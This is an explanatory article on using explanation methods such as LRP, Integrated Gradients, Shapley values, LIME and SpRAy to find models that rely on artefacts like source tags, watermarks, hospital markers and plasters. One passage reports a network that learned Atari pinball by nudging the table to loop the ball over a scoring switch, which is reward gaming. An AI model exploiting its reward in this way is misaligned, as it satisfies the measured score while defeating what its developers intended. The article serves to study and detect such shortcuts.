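# Using Explanation Methods to Check What a Model Learned: Artefacts, Fairness and Intended Behaviour

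## Why is test accuracy not enough, and what can an explanation add?

Explanation methods are techniques for finding out what a trained machine-learning model's output depended on. They can help check whether a model gives right answers for a wrong reason, which test accuracy does not reveal. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten showed to German crowds in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people looked for trickery and found none.

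The psychologist Oskar Pfungst published the solution in *Clever Hans* in 1907. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap the numeral on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the numeral and 8% if nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when they did know. Pfungst then put blinders on the horse. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 2 of 35 when he could not.

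So Hans needed to see something. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which made Hans start tapping. When the taps reached the number they expected, they unintentionally jerked their heads up slightly, which made him stop. To make sure, Pfungst produced the movements deliberately. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

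The horse would have kept its excellent record over any number of further sums, as long as the people asking knew the answers. Only a test in which the questioner's posture no longer depended on the right answer could show whether the horse was doing arithmetic or reading body language. To design such a test, someone first needed an idea of what the horse might be using.

### What a test score leaves open

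Supervised training starts from n examples, each an input x with a label y, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower an average loss:

L = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The expression does not take into account the reason for an answer. Suppose every horse picture in a collection carries a photographer's tag and no other picture does. A model that detects horses and a model that detects tags then have the same loss, so nothing in the loss favours the horse detector, and training may well produce the tag detector. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a "simplicity bias" in neural networks, meaning that when several cues predict the label, training tends to pick up the easiest to fit, such as a background texture, a colour cast or a watermark,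 and to neglect more complex features that belong to the task.

Developers normally hold back part of the data and measure accuracy on it. This catches a model that has memorised individual examples, but not one that relies on an accidental pattern found throughout the collection, because the held-back pictures came from the same place as the rest. Delzer and Bender point out that the same spurious correlations often appear in both the validation data, which developers use to choose between models, and the final test data, so neither check reveals that the score is inflated. Even an imperfect correlation can go unnoticed. If the tag and label disagree in one test picture out of a hundred, a model that detects only the tag still scores 99%.

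Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a case in which choosing by test accuracy gives the wrong model. They compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on the original posts, the other on a version from which many features that would not carry over to other texts had been removed. The first classifier scored higher than the second on held-back posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a separate dataset about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Message headers were part of the reason, as the word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

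Fresh data exposed the problem here, but only data without the accidental correlation can do this, and a developer who does not suspect such a correlation cannot know which data lack it. An explanation can lead the developer to suspect one, sometimes from very little data. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that in the extreme case a single test image is enough to show that a classifier relies on a copyright tag, whereas an accuracy figure needs a large test set.

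There is some direct evidence that explanations help people suspect a flawed model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which patches of each image had contributed to the label, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was small, and the same students answered both times, so the first round of questions could have influenced their second answers. It also did not test a sound classifier, so it does not measure how often explanations raise false alarms.

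### What there is to check

An explanation can help with three different worries, and they call for different standards of what is right.

Training faithfulness means that a model learned the relation its training was meant to teach, not an accidental pattern in the training data. That pattern is often an artefact, such as a tag, watermark or scanner mark, that occurs with the label but has nothing to do with the task. Training faithfulness is judged against the task, and a model that lacks it will eventually lose accuracy when it is used on data without the artefact.

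Fairness is different because a model can be unfair without losing accuracy. A lender's model that never receives an applicant's race might still use postcode as a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. If postcode is correlated with default rates, the correlation will hold on fresh data too. Using it may still violate a moral or legal norm about how to treat people, and test accuracy does not measure whether it does.

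With intended behaviour, the fault lies in the score that training maximised. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that learned to play an Atari pinball game from its points. The network nudged the virtual table so that the ball ran back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, without using the flippers. These points were valid under the program's rules, so measuring them again would only confirm that the network was a good player.

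In each case, the explanation only shows what the output depended on. People who know the task have to decide whether that dependence reflects an accident, unfair treatment or a loophole.

In this field, "faithful" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. An explanation is faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depended on, even if the model is bad. Samek and Müller discuss a popular way of grading heatmaps, which are attribution scores drawn over an image. A heatmap passes if its highest point lies on the object that the label names. A heatmap for a horse classifier that detects a tag would fail this test because its highest point lies on the tag, even though it accurately shows what the classifier used.

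The opposite error is more dangerous. If a model relies on the tag and an unfaithful explanation highlights the horse, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model works as intended. It is also hard to tell from a strange heatmap whether the model or the method is at fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, say that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the method and side effects of altering the data. They therefore wrote down properties that any sensible method should have and looked for a method that has them. Other researchers have since doubted whether some heatmaps depend at all on what the model learned.

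### A score small enough to work by hand

It helps to have a model whose workings are known. Let *shape* be 1 if a picture shows the shape of a horse and 0 otherwise, let *tag* be 1 if the picture carries a tag, and let the "horse" score be

f = 2·shape + 5·tag + 1·shape·tag

An empty picture scores 0, an untagged horse 2, a tag without a horse 5, and a tagged horse 8. The tagged horse scores one point more than the sum of 2 and 5 because of an interaction, which adds a point only when both features are present. The model relies mainly on the tag, and a useful explanation of the tagged horse's score should show this. The methods mostly do, but they don't all return the same numbers because they measure different things.

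### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. The oldest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. For the tagged horse, the gradient is 2 + tag = 3 for shape and 5 + shape = 6 for tag. These add up to 9, one more than the score, because both gradients include the whole interaction between shape and tag. More generally, Lapuschkin and colleagues stress that a gradient describes how the output varies near a given input but does not account for the output itself.

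The gradient can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The same problem often arises with a confident classifier, because its output is already near its maximum.

Integrated Gradients, their remedy, adds up gradients along the way instead of taking one at the end. The analyst picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, for instance a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x. The attribution to feature i is

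IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, the integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1. For the tagged horse, both features grow together from 0 to 1, so shape receives the integral of 2 + α, which is 2.5, and tag the integral of 5 + α, which is 5.5. The total is 8. This is no coincidence: the attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

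Changing the baseline can change the attribution even when the model and the prediction stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a product of two features, and it also happens with the horse score. If the baseline is an untagged horse instead of an empty picture, Integrated Gradients gives shape 0 and tag 6. Neither result is a mistake, because the attribution from the empty picture accounts for all 8 points, while the one from the untagged horse accounts for the 6 points that separate a tagged horse from an untagged one.

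Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It starts with the output value and hands it down, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j has received, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically its activation times the connecting weight. The fractions for each neuron add to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance and the input scores sum to f(x), which is LRP's conservation rule. The method takes little compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

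To apply LRP to the horse score, we have to build the score as a network. A hidden neuron computes max(0, shape + tag − 1), which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The output neuron then receives 2 from shape, 5 from tag and 1 from the hidden neuron, and LRP distributes its 8 points back in those amounts. Shape and tag contribute equally to the hidden neuron, so LRP splits that neuron's point evenly between them. The totals are again 2.5 for shape and 5.5 for tag.

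But a different network can compute the same function. A hidden neuron that computes max(0, 2·shape + tag − 2) gives the same value as before for each of the four possible pictures. Shape now contributes 2 and tag contributes 1, so LRP assigns about 2.67 to shape and 5.33 to tag. The explanation has changed, although the score is the same for every possible picture. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP on this ground because they hold that two networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions. The objection has force if the aim is to explain the function, but it may matter less to someone who wants to know how this particular network computes it.

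Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with S running over all sets that leave i out. In words: let the features arrive one at a time, note how much the score rises when i arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. With absent features set to zero, the horse score has only two orders. If shape arrives first it adds 2 and the tag then adds 6. If the tag arrives first it adds 5 and shape then adds 3. Shape averages 2.5 and tag 5.5, which together make 8.

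This rule is attractive because it follows from modest demands. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consider all explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, a class that includes LRP. They ask that the numbers sum to the model's output, that a missing feature get zero, and that a feature's number never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much or more, whatever other features are present. Only the Shapley values meet all three demands. The Shapley rule and Integrated Gradients agree on the horse score, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller all along the path, while the Shapley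 rule assigns half to each. They concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

SHAP, the toolkit that Lundberg and Lee built on this idea, needs a definition of v(S) that works for real models, which usually cannot run with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output given the known features. This definition can hide how much a model relies on a spurious feature. Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show horses with tags, the other half contain neither horse nor tag, and the average score is 4. Learning that a picture shows a horse raises the expected score to 8, because every horse picture has a tag. Learning that it has a tag also raises the expected score to 8. The conditional version therefore divides the 4-point increase equally, 2 for shape and 2 for tag, even though the model relies more on the tag.

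The alternative is to fill in each absent feature at random from other pictures, ignoring the correlation. Lundberg and Lee allow this as a shortcut that assumes the features are independent. It gives 1.25 to shape and 2.75 to tag, which again shows that the model relies more on the tag. However, the model has to score untagged horses and tags without horses, which the data never contained, and its output on such pictures may mean little. The exact formula also needs 2^d evaluations for d features, which is impractical beyond about 20 features except for special types of model, so most implementations use sampling.

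LIME, the method behind the husky experiment, treats the model as a sealed box. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, words for a text or patches of similar pixels for an image. Then it makes many altered copies with random parts removed, runs the model on every copy, and fits a simple linear model g to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Formally it minimises

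Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z ranges over the copies, π(z) is the closeness weight and Ω penalises an explanation with too many parts. The weights of g are the explanation.

The linear model for the horse score, fitted to the four possible pictures with equal weight, is −0.25 + 2.5·shape + 5.5·tag. It gives the tagged horse 7.75 rather than 8. The closeness weights change the model further. As the empty picture, the least similar of the four, gets less weight, the coefficients approach 3 and 6, the same as the gradient. Lundberg and Lee identified the weighting that makes this kind of regression return exact Shapley values, and it differs from LIME's original weights, which were chosen by rule of thumb. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches cannot explain that label under any weighting, because the sepia covers the whole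 photograph.

| Method | Question | Shape | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score move if the feature changes slightly? | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, from an empty picture | How did the score build up from nothing? | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, from an untagged horse | What did tagging the horse add? | 0 | 6 |
| LRP, first wiring | How does the output divide along the network's connections? | 2.5 | 5.5 |
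| Shapley values, absent features at zero | What does the feature add on average, over all orders of arrival? | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Shapley values, conditional | How much does knowing the feature change the expected score? | 2 | 2 |
| LIME, equal weights | Which simple rule best imitates the model around this input? | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Two features and one small interaction already produce this much spread. The spread is wider on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that an attribution is meaningful only together with its baseline, its treatment of absent features and its other settings, none of which a heatmap shows on its own.

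### Concepts, altered inputs, training examples and internal features

Attributions are scores for pixels or words, and a person still has to see a "tag" in a cluster of bright pixels. Concept vectors start from the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect a set of examples that share a concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures; about 30 images were enough in some of their experiments. They run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary that this classifier draws. The sensitivity of a class to the concept is then a directional derivative,

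S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the layer's activations for input x and h computes the class score from them. It measures how fast the "zebra" score rises if the activations move a little in the "striped" direction.

Kim and colleagues then score a whole class by the fraction of its pictures for which S(x) is positive. This score describes all zebra pictures together, whereas a heatmap describes only one picture. However, the score doesn't reflect the size of the effect. If a layer held only two numbers, shape and tag, the sensitivity for a tagged horse would be 3 to shape and 6 to tag, and both concepts would get a class score of 1. Both scores would still be 1 if the tag weight were 0.05 instead of 5.

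Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector. To guard against this, the training is repeated, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and a concept is kept only if its class scores differ significantly from 0.5. The example pictures also need to be chosen carefully. A vector trained on photographs of chief executives ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes, presumably because of the suits. Likewise, an analyst who trains a "tag" vector only on tagged horses will get a vector that mixes tag with horse.

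A counterfactual example is an input changed just enough to flip the model's decision, which shows a person what would have had to be different. Formally, it is the x* that minimises the distance d(x, x*) among all inputs that the model labels differently from x. Suppose the horse model answers "horse" whenever the score exceeds 4. Removing the tag leaves a score of 2 and flips the answer, while removing the shape leaves 5 and does not, so the nearest counterfactual is the same horse without its tag. The result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 1, no single removal flips the answer, so the counterfactual has to drop both features and does not show that the tag weighs more. In a photograph, the tag is not a separate feature that can be switched off, so the method has to construct the altered picture, ideally without changing anything else.

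Ranking training examples by influence turns from the input to the data. It asks how the loss on one prediction would change if training had gone ahead without a given example. Retraining once per example is out of the question for a large dataset, so the usual approach approximates the change for training example z as

(1/n) · ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The two gradients are gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, one for the prediction in question and one for z. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A large positive value means that leaving z out would have made this prediction worse. The formula assumes that training settled at a minimum of the loss, which is only roughly true of large networks. If a model relies on tags, the top of the list for a tagged horse should contain other tagged pictures, whatever the breed or pose. Samek and Müller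 see the distinctive use of such methods as being able to reveal biases in the data itself.

Concept vectors have an obvious gap, which is that the analyst must think of the concept first. Sparse autoencoders try to fill it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations a of the model under study. It expands them into a longer list of features h and then rebuilds them:

h = max(0, W·a + b), â = V·h + c

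Training lowers ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σhᵢ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero for any one input, in the hope that each remaining feature stands for one thing. People or another model name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. If these are tagged horses, tagged cars and tagged boats, "tag" is a reasonable name, though still a guess from examples. The difference between a and â, which the reconstruction misses, has no name. This method addresses the open-ended question of which features the model was computing here, including any that nobody had thought to look for.

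### From explanation to test

None of these outputs alone establishes what a model relies on. Sarpong and Commey insist on distinguishing an attribution, which divides up a score relative to some reference, from a causal effect, which is what happens when someone changes a feature from outside. Getting from one to the other takes the steps that Pfungst took with the horse. He turned his explanation, the head movements, into the hypothesis that Hans would tap past the right answer if the head stayed down. Then he intervened by keeping his head down.

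For the tagged horse, the explanation assigns 5.5 of the 8 points to the tag, which suggests the hypothesis that the model relies more on the tag than on the horse. To test this, we delete the tag and run the model again. The score falls to 2, not to 8 − 5.5 = 2.5, because deleting the tag also removes the whole interaction point that it shares with the horse. A Shapley value is an average over orders of arrival and does not give the effect of any single deletion, so the prediction has to be about the change the experimenter will make. A sensible prediction here is that the score will fall by more than half when the tag is deleted and by less than half when the horse is deleted. Both parts hold, since the score falls to 2 without the tag and to 5 without the horse.

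Adding the tag as well as removing it makes the test harder to pass by luck. If the classifier relies on the tag, adding it to an empty picture should raise the score a good deal, and it does, from 0 to 5. Lapuschkin and colleagues made both changes with a real classifier. They cut the tag out of horse pictures and pasted it onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse. For the pinball player, the corresponding change is to make nudging tilt the table, and the player's points should then fall sharply.

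Sundararajan and colleagues point out that deleting part of a picture makes it unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Cutting a patch of the same size from an empty part of the picture provides a comparison. If that lowers the score as much as removing the tag does, the experiment has shown only that the model handles holes badly. If the score barely changes when the tag is removed, the explanation was unfaithful or someone misread it, and the search for what the model uses has to start again.

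## How do explanations expose a model that relies on tags, watermarks or other artefacts?

The classifier that labelled a tagged car a horse was one of two models compared on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object to recognise. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that gathers statistics on small patterns of light and dark from the whole picture and from seven parts of it, then feeds them to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a far larger photo collection, and then on PASCAL pictures.

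The Fisher vector classifier and the network scored almost the same on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision here measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures. The network was well ahead over all 20 classes (72.12% against 59.99%), but these figures gave no reason to suspect the horse detector in particular.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to make heatmaps for the two models. The network's relevance lay on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was concentrated in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the source of the photograph. They then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the data, which came from the same online collection of horse photographs. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

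Editing the pictures confirmed what the heatmaps suggested. When the tag was removed from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. Without the tag, the classifier also correctly found no horse in the picture of a sports car on a green meadow, so the meadow alone was not enough to make it predict one. These were single pictures, but across all the horse test pictures, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

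*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the PASCAL horse images with a different method, which samples many heatmaps for a single prediction. This helps a user tell a stray highlight from a feature the model uses consistently. Two suspicious features, the watermark in one picture and the rider in another, each contributed strongly to "horse" in 95% of the samples.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of their models learned to use the tag. The Fisher vector classifier describes each part of the picture separately, so a tag that always sits in the same corner gets its own set of inputs. It was also trained on a small, uniform set of images, whereas the network started with features learned from ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel".

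The same classifier relied on surroundings for other classes too. It recognised boats by the water below them and labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane. To measure this reliance, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The ratio was especially high for "boat" and "aeroplane", two classes that the classifier predicted well. Water is a less clear-cut artefact than a tag because boats are usually on water. Whether the reliance matters depends on where someone wants to use the model.

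### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Looking at heatmaps one by one takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. If a model uses the same artefact in many pictures, their heatmaps should look alike even where the pictures differ.

SpRAy starts by computing an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class and shrinking all the heatmaps to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 × 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50. The next step is a graph in which each heatmap is a node, linked to the k heatmaps most similar to it, with k = log n for n heatmaps. The link wᵢⱼ is 1 if either heatmap is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. These links give the graph Laplacian,

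L = D − W

where W is the matrix of links and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each node. (In practice they used a normalised version, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

The eigenvalues of L show how many groups there are. For any set of numbers v, one for each node,

vᵀLv = ½ · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

This is zero only if linked nodes always have the same number, so every group without links to the rest adds one eigenvalue of zero. For example, four heatmaps might include two that highlight a tag and two that highlight a horse, with one link inside each pair. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. If we add a weak link of 0.1 between the pairs, they become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The two small values are still followed by a jump, called the eigengap, which indicates two nearly separate groups. Real heatmaps seldom form completely separate groups, so analysts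 look for the gap rather than exact zeros. They then apply a standard clustering method to the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group. Finally, a person looks at each group and decides whether the feature its heatmaps share belongs to the task.

For the Fisher vector classifier and the class "horse", SpRAy found four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider;
- detecting a source tag in portrait-format pictures;
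- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding;
- detecting a source tag in landscape-format pictures.

The tag accounts for two groups, presumably because shrinking pictures of different formats to the same square puts it in different places. Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran the analysis on the pictures themselves and on the network's heatmaps. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which means a single group. The tagged pictures therefore stood out only in how the Fisher vector classifier used them.

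The hurdles show why it helps to have heatmaps as well as scores. Both models recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle itself. The network's relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees, and pictures with hurdles mostly show a horse from the front in mid-jump. A comparison of scores alone would suggest that both models relied on the hurdles.

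SpRAy also found an artefact in the network, which had until then seemed to be the sound one of the two models. SpRAy's eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square inputs, so the developers had extended each photograph by copying its outermost pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced strips of plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Searching the original photographs would not have revealed the strips either, because preprocessing added them.

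To test the suspicion, they made the pictures square in other ways. In aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise lowered it the most, and sky-blue strips lowered it less than cropping or randomly coloured strips. In pictures without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. This fits how people photograph aeroplanes, with the camera tilted up and only sky above and below. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane, so the strips were only a contributing cue, unlike the tag in the Fisher vector classifier.

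### Watermarks in ImageNet

PASCAL VOC has few enough classes for a person to compare their eigenvalues, but the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore extends SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes automatically. The method clusters the heatmaps of a class in several ways, measures how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within each one, and averages the results. A high score means that the model handles some pictures of the class very differently from the rest.

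They applied this to VGG-16, a widely used image network, and checked the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones by hand. Within the top 20, a higher score strongly indicated an artefact. In the other two sets, the score predicted artefacts hardly better than chance, and even the lowest-ranked classes occasionally had them. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding which classes to check first, but a low score does not rule out an artefact.

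The best-known example is the class "carton", where many pictures have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Some also have a watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right, which occurs in many other classes too. In the class "stole", a cluster of heatmaps highlighted the heads of the mannequins wearing the garments. Other clusters contained pictures of garbage trucks with a watermark and pictures of mountain bikes with a grey border. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters were valid pictures of trunks, and the suspicious one, which highlighted men's upper bodies, ranked third out of 32. A program that flagged the most distinct cluster would therefore have flagged the wrong one.

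Anders and colleagues then added some of these artefacts to every validation picture in 100 classes. The cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle made accuracy collapse. The garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, which surprised them because the heatmaps had highlighted it strongly. An artefact can evidently contribute to a class's score without outweighing the rest of the picture.

Searching for odd examples directly, without explanations, can miss an artefact. Anders and colleagues placed a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a set of small photographs, then ranked the pictures by how much their activations stood out. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patched picture ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, was about 0.5, no better than chance. It rose to 1.0 when the patched pictures came from other classes and carried the false label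 "airplane". Those pictures stood out because they showed other objects, such as ships, and not because of the patch.

SpRAy can also miss artefacts. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, and for each network they gave a different digit a distinctive colour in 20% of its examples. They coloured all the test digits to measure how far each network relied on the colour. The heatmaps separated well for six of the ten digits. However, the network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other digits in that colour for an 8, and SpRAy did not detect this. Delzer and Bender also report that SpRAy performs poorly when the features are complex or when very few examples lack the artefact.

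Another difficulty is that SpRAy compares heatmaps place by place, while a watermark can move around. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, divide up each heatmap instead of sorting whole heatmaps into groups. They take the activations a at one layer and a vector c that describes how strongly the output responds to each of them. A matrix U_k picks out one set of directions, and the relevance of this set is

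R_k = (U_kᵀa)ᵀ(U_kᵀc)

The method searches for sets whose relevance captures different parts of the model's strategy and draws a separate heatmap for each set. One of the four sets for "carton" highlighted the Chinese characters. That set's relevance distinguished watermarked cartons from others with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters. Chormai and colleagues also pasted the characters onto a quarter of the pictures from classes that VGG-16 tends to confuse with cartons, such as crates and envelopes. Accuracy on this small task fell from around 82% to 76%.

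Once researchers knew about the characters, they could test which other classes responded to them. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added seven random symbols at a random place to copies of 998 ImageNet pictures. They used Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits, and ran the originals and the marked copies through 20 networks trained on ImageNet. For each class, they used AUC to measure how well its output score separated marked from unmarked pictures.

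Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. The classes sensitive to them included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", where text has no obvious place, while the classes most sensitive to other scripts included "web site" and "book jacket", which naturally contain text. In the GoogLeNet network, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. Some scores fell reliably when the characters appeared. A class score can rise a good deal and still stay below the score of the right class, so a higher score does not always change the model's answer. Bykov and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which transparent Chinese watermarks lowered performance on ImageNet's validation pictures by 10.6% on average.

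### Hospital markers and plasters

Medical images are prone to artefacts because hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. Delzer and Bender describe a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific markers. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital helped the network predict the diagnosis. They also mention networks that based cancer predictions on the staining patterns of a particular scanner or laboratory.

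In photographs of skin, the artefact can be a plaster. The ISIC 2019 collection is used to train models to classify moles, melanomas and other skin changes. Some of its pictures show a colourful plaster next to the spot, and all of these belong to the largest class, benign moles (melanocytic nevi). Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on the collection, and it reached 82.15% accuracy on held-out pictures. If the network has learned to associate plasters with benign moles, it may miss a cancer with a plaster beside it.

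Anders and colleagues trained a concept vector on pictures with and without plasters and added it to the network's activations for every picture. They did this rather than paste in a standard plaster because plasters vary in colour, shape and position. Adding the vector at a late layer raised the average probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered that of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11.

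This result shows that the vector stands for something the network associates with moles, but that something may not be plasters. The paper checks this with heatmaps for the linear classifier behind the vector. At the late layer, the heatmaps highlighted precisely the plasters, while at an earlier layer they also covered part of the mole. The late-layer vector therefore seems to represent plasters well. Because the experiment changed the activations directly, it doesn't show how often a real plaster would change a diagnosis.

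### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

All these models learned from labelled examples, but models trained without labels can also pick up artefacts. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn what normal examples look like and flag anything that differs. It compared their heatmaps with outlines of the actual anomalies. Every model in the study was sometimes right for a wrong reason, and the wrong reasons differed between models.

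*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines the practical consequences of such a fault in a simple detector that looks for defects in photographs of factory products. Its anomaly score is roughly the pixel-by-pixel distance to the most similar pictures of flawless products. The detector did well on five products, with an average F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. The heatmaps lay mostly on the defects but partly on empty background.

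To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts the picture into frequencies and back. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. The background relevance came mainly from high frequencies, meaning fine differences between neighbouring pixels that have nothing to do with defects. They then switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out these differences. As a result, all the anomaly scores fell, many defective products dropped below the alarm threshold, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

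The consequences can spread further when the flawed model is a foundation model, which developers train once on a large and general collection and others adapt for their own purposes. Such a model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar pictures similar representations. An ordinary heatmap needs a class score to explain, and a representation has none. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why two pictures x and x′ count as similar. If Φ_k is the k-th number in the representation, their similarity is the sum of the products Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′), and the explanation is

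BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every pixel score from one picture by every pixel score from the other, which gives a score for each pair of pixels. Suppose a representation has two numbers, *shape* and 3·*tag*. Two tagged horses then have a similarity of 1·1 + 3·3 = 10, and BiLRP assigns 9 of the 10 points to the pair of tags.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to three foundation models. CLIP learned by matching pictures from the internet to their captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from pictures alone, by giving similar representations to different crops of the same picture. When comparing two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP relied partly on a logo in the corner, while the other two models relied on the trucks. When comparing pictures of people with fish, all three relied on the people rather than the fish.

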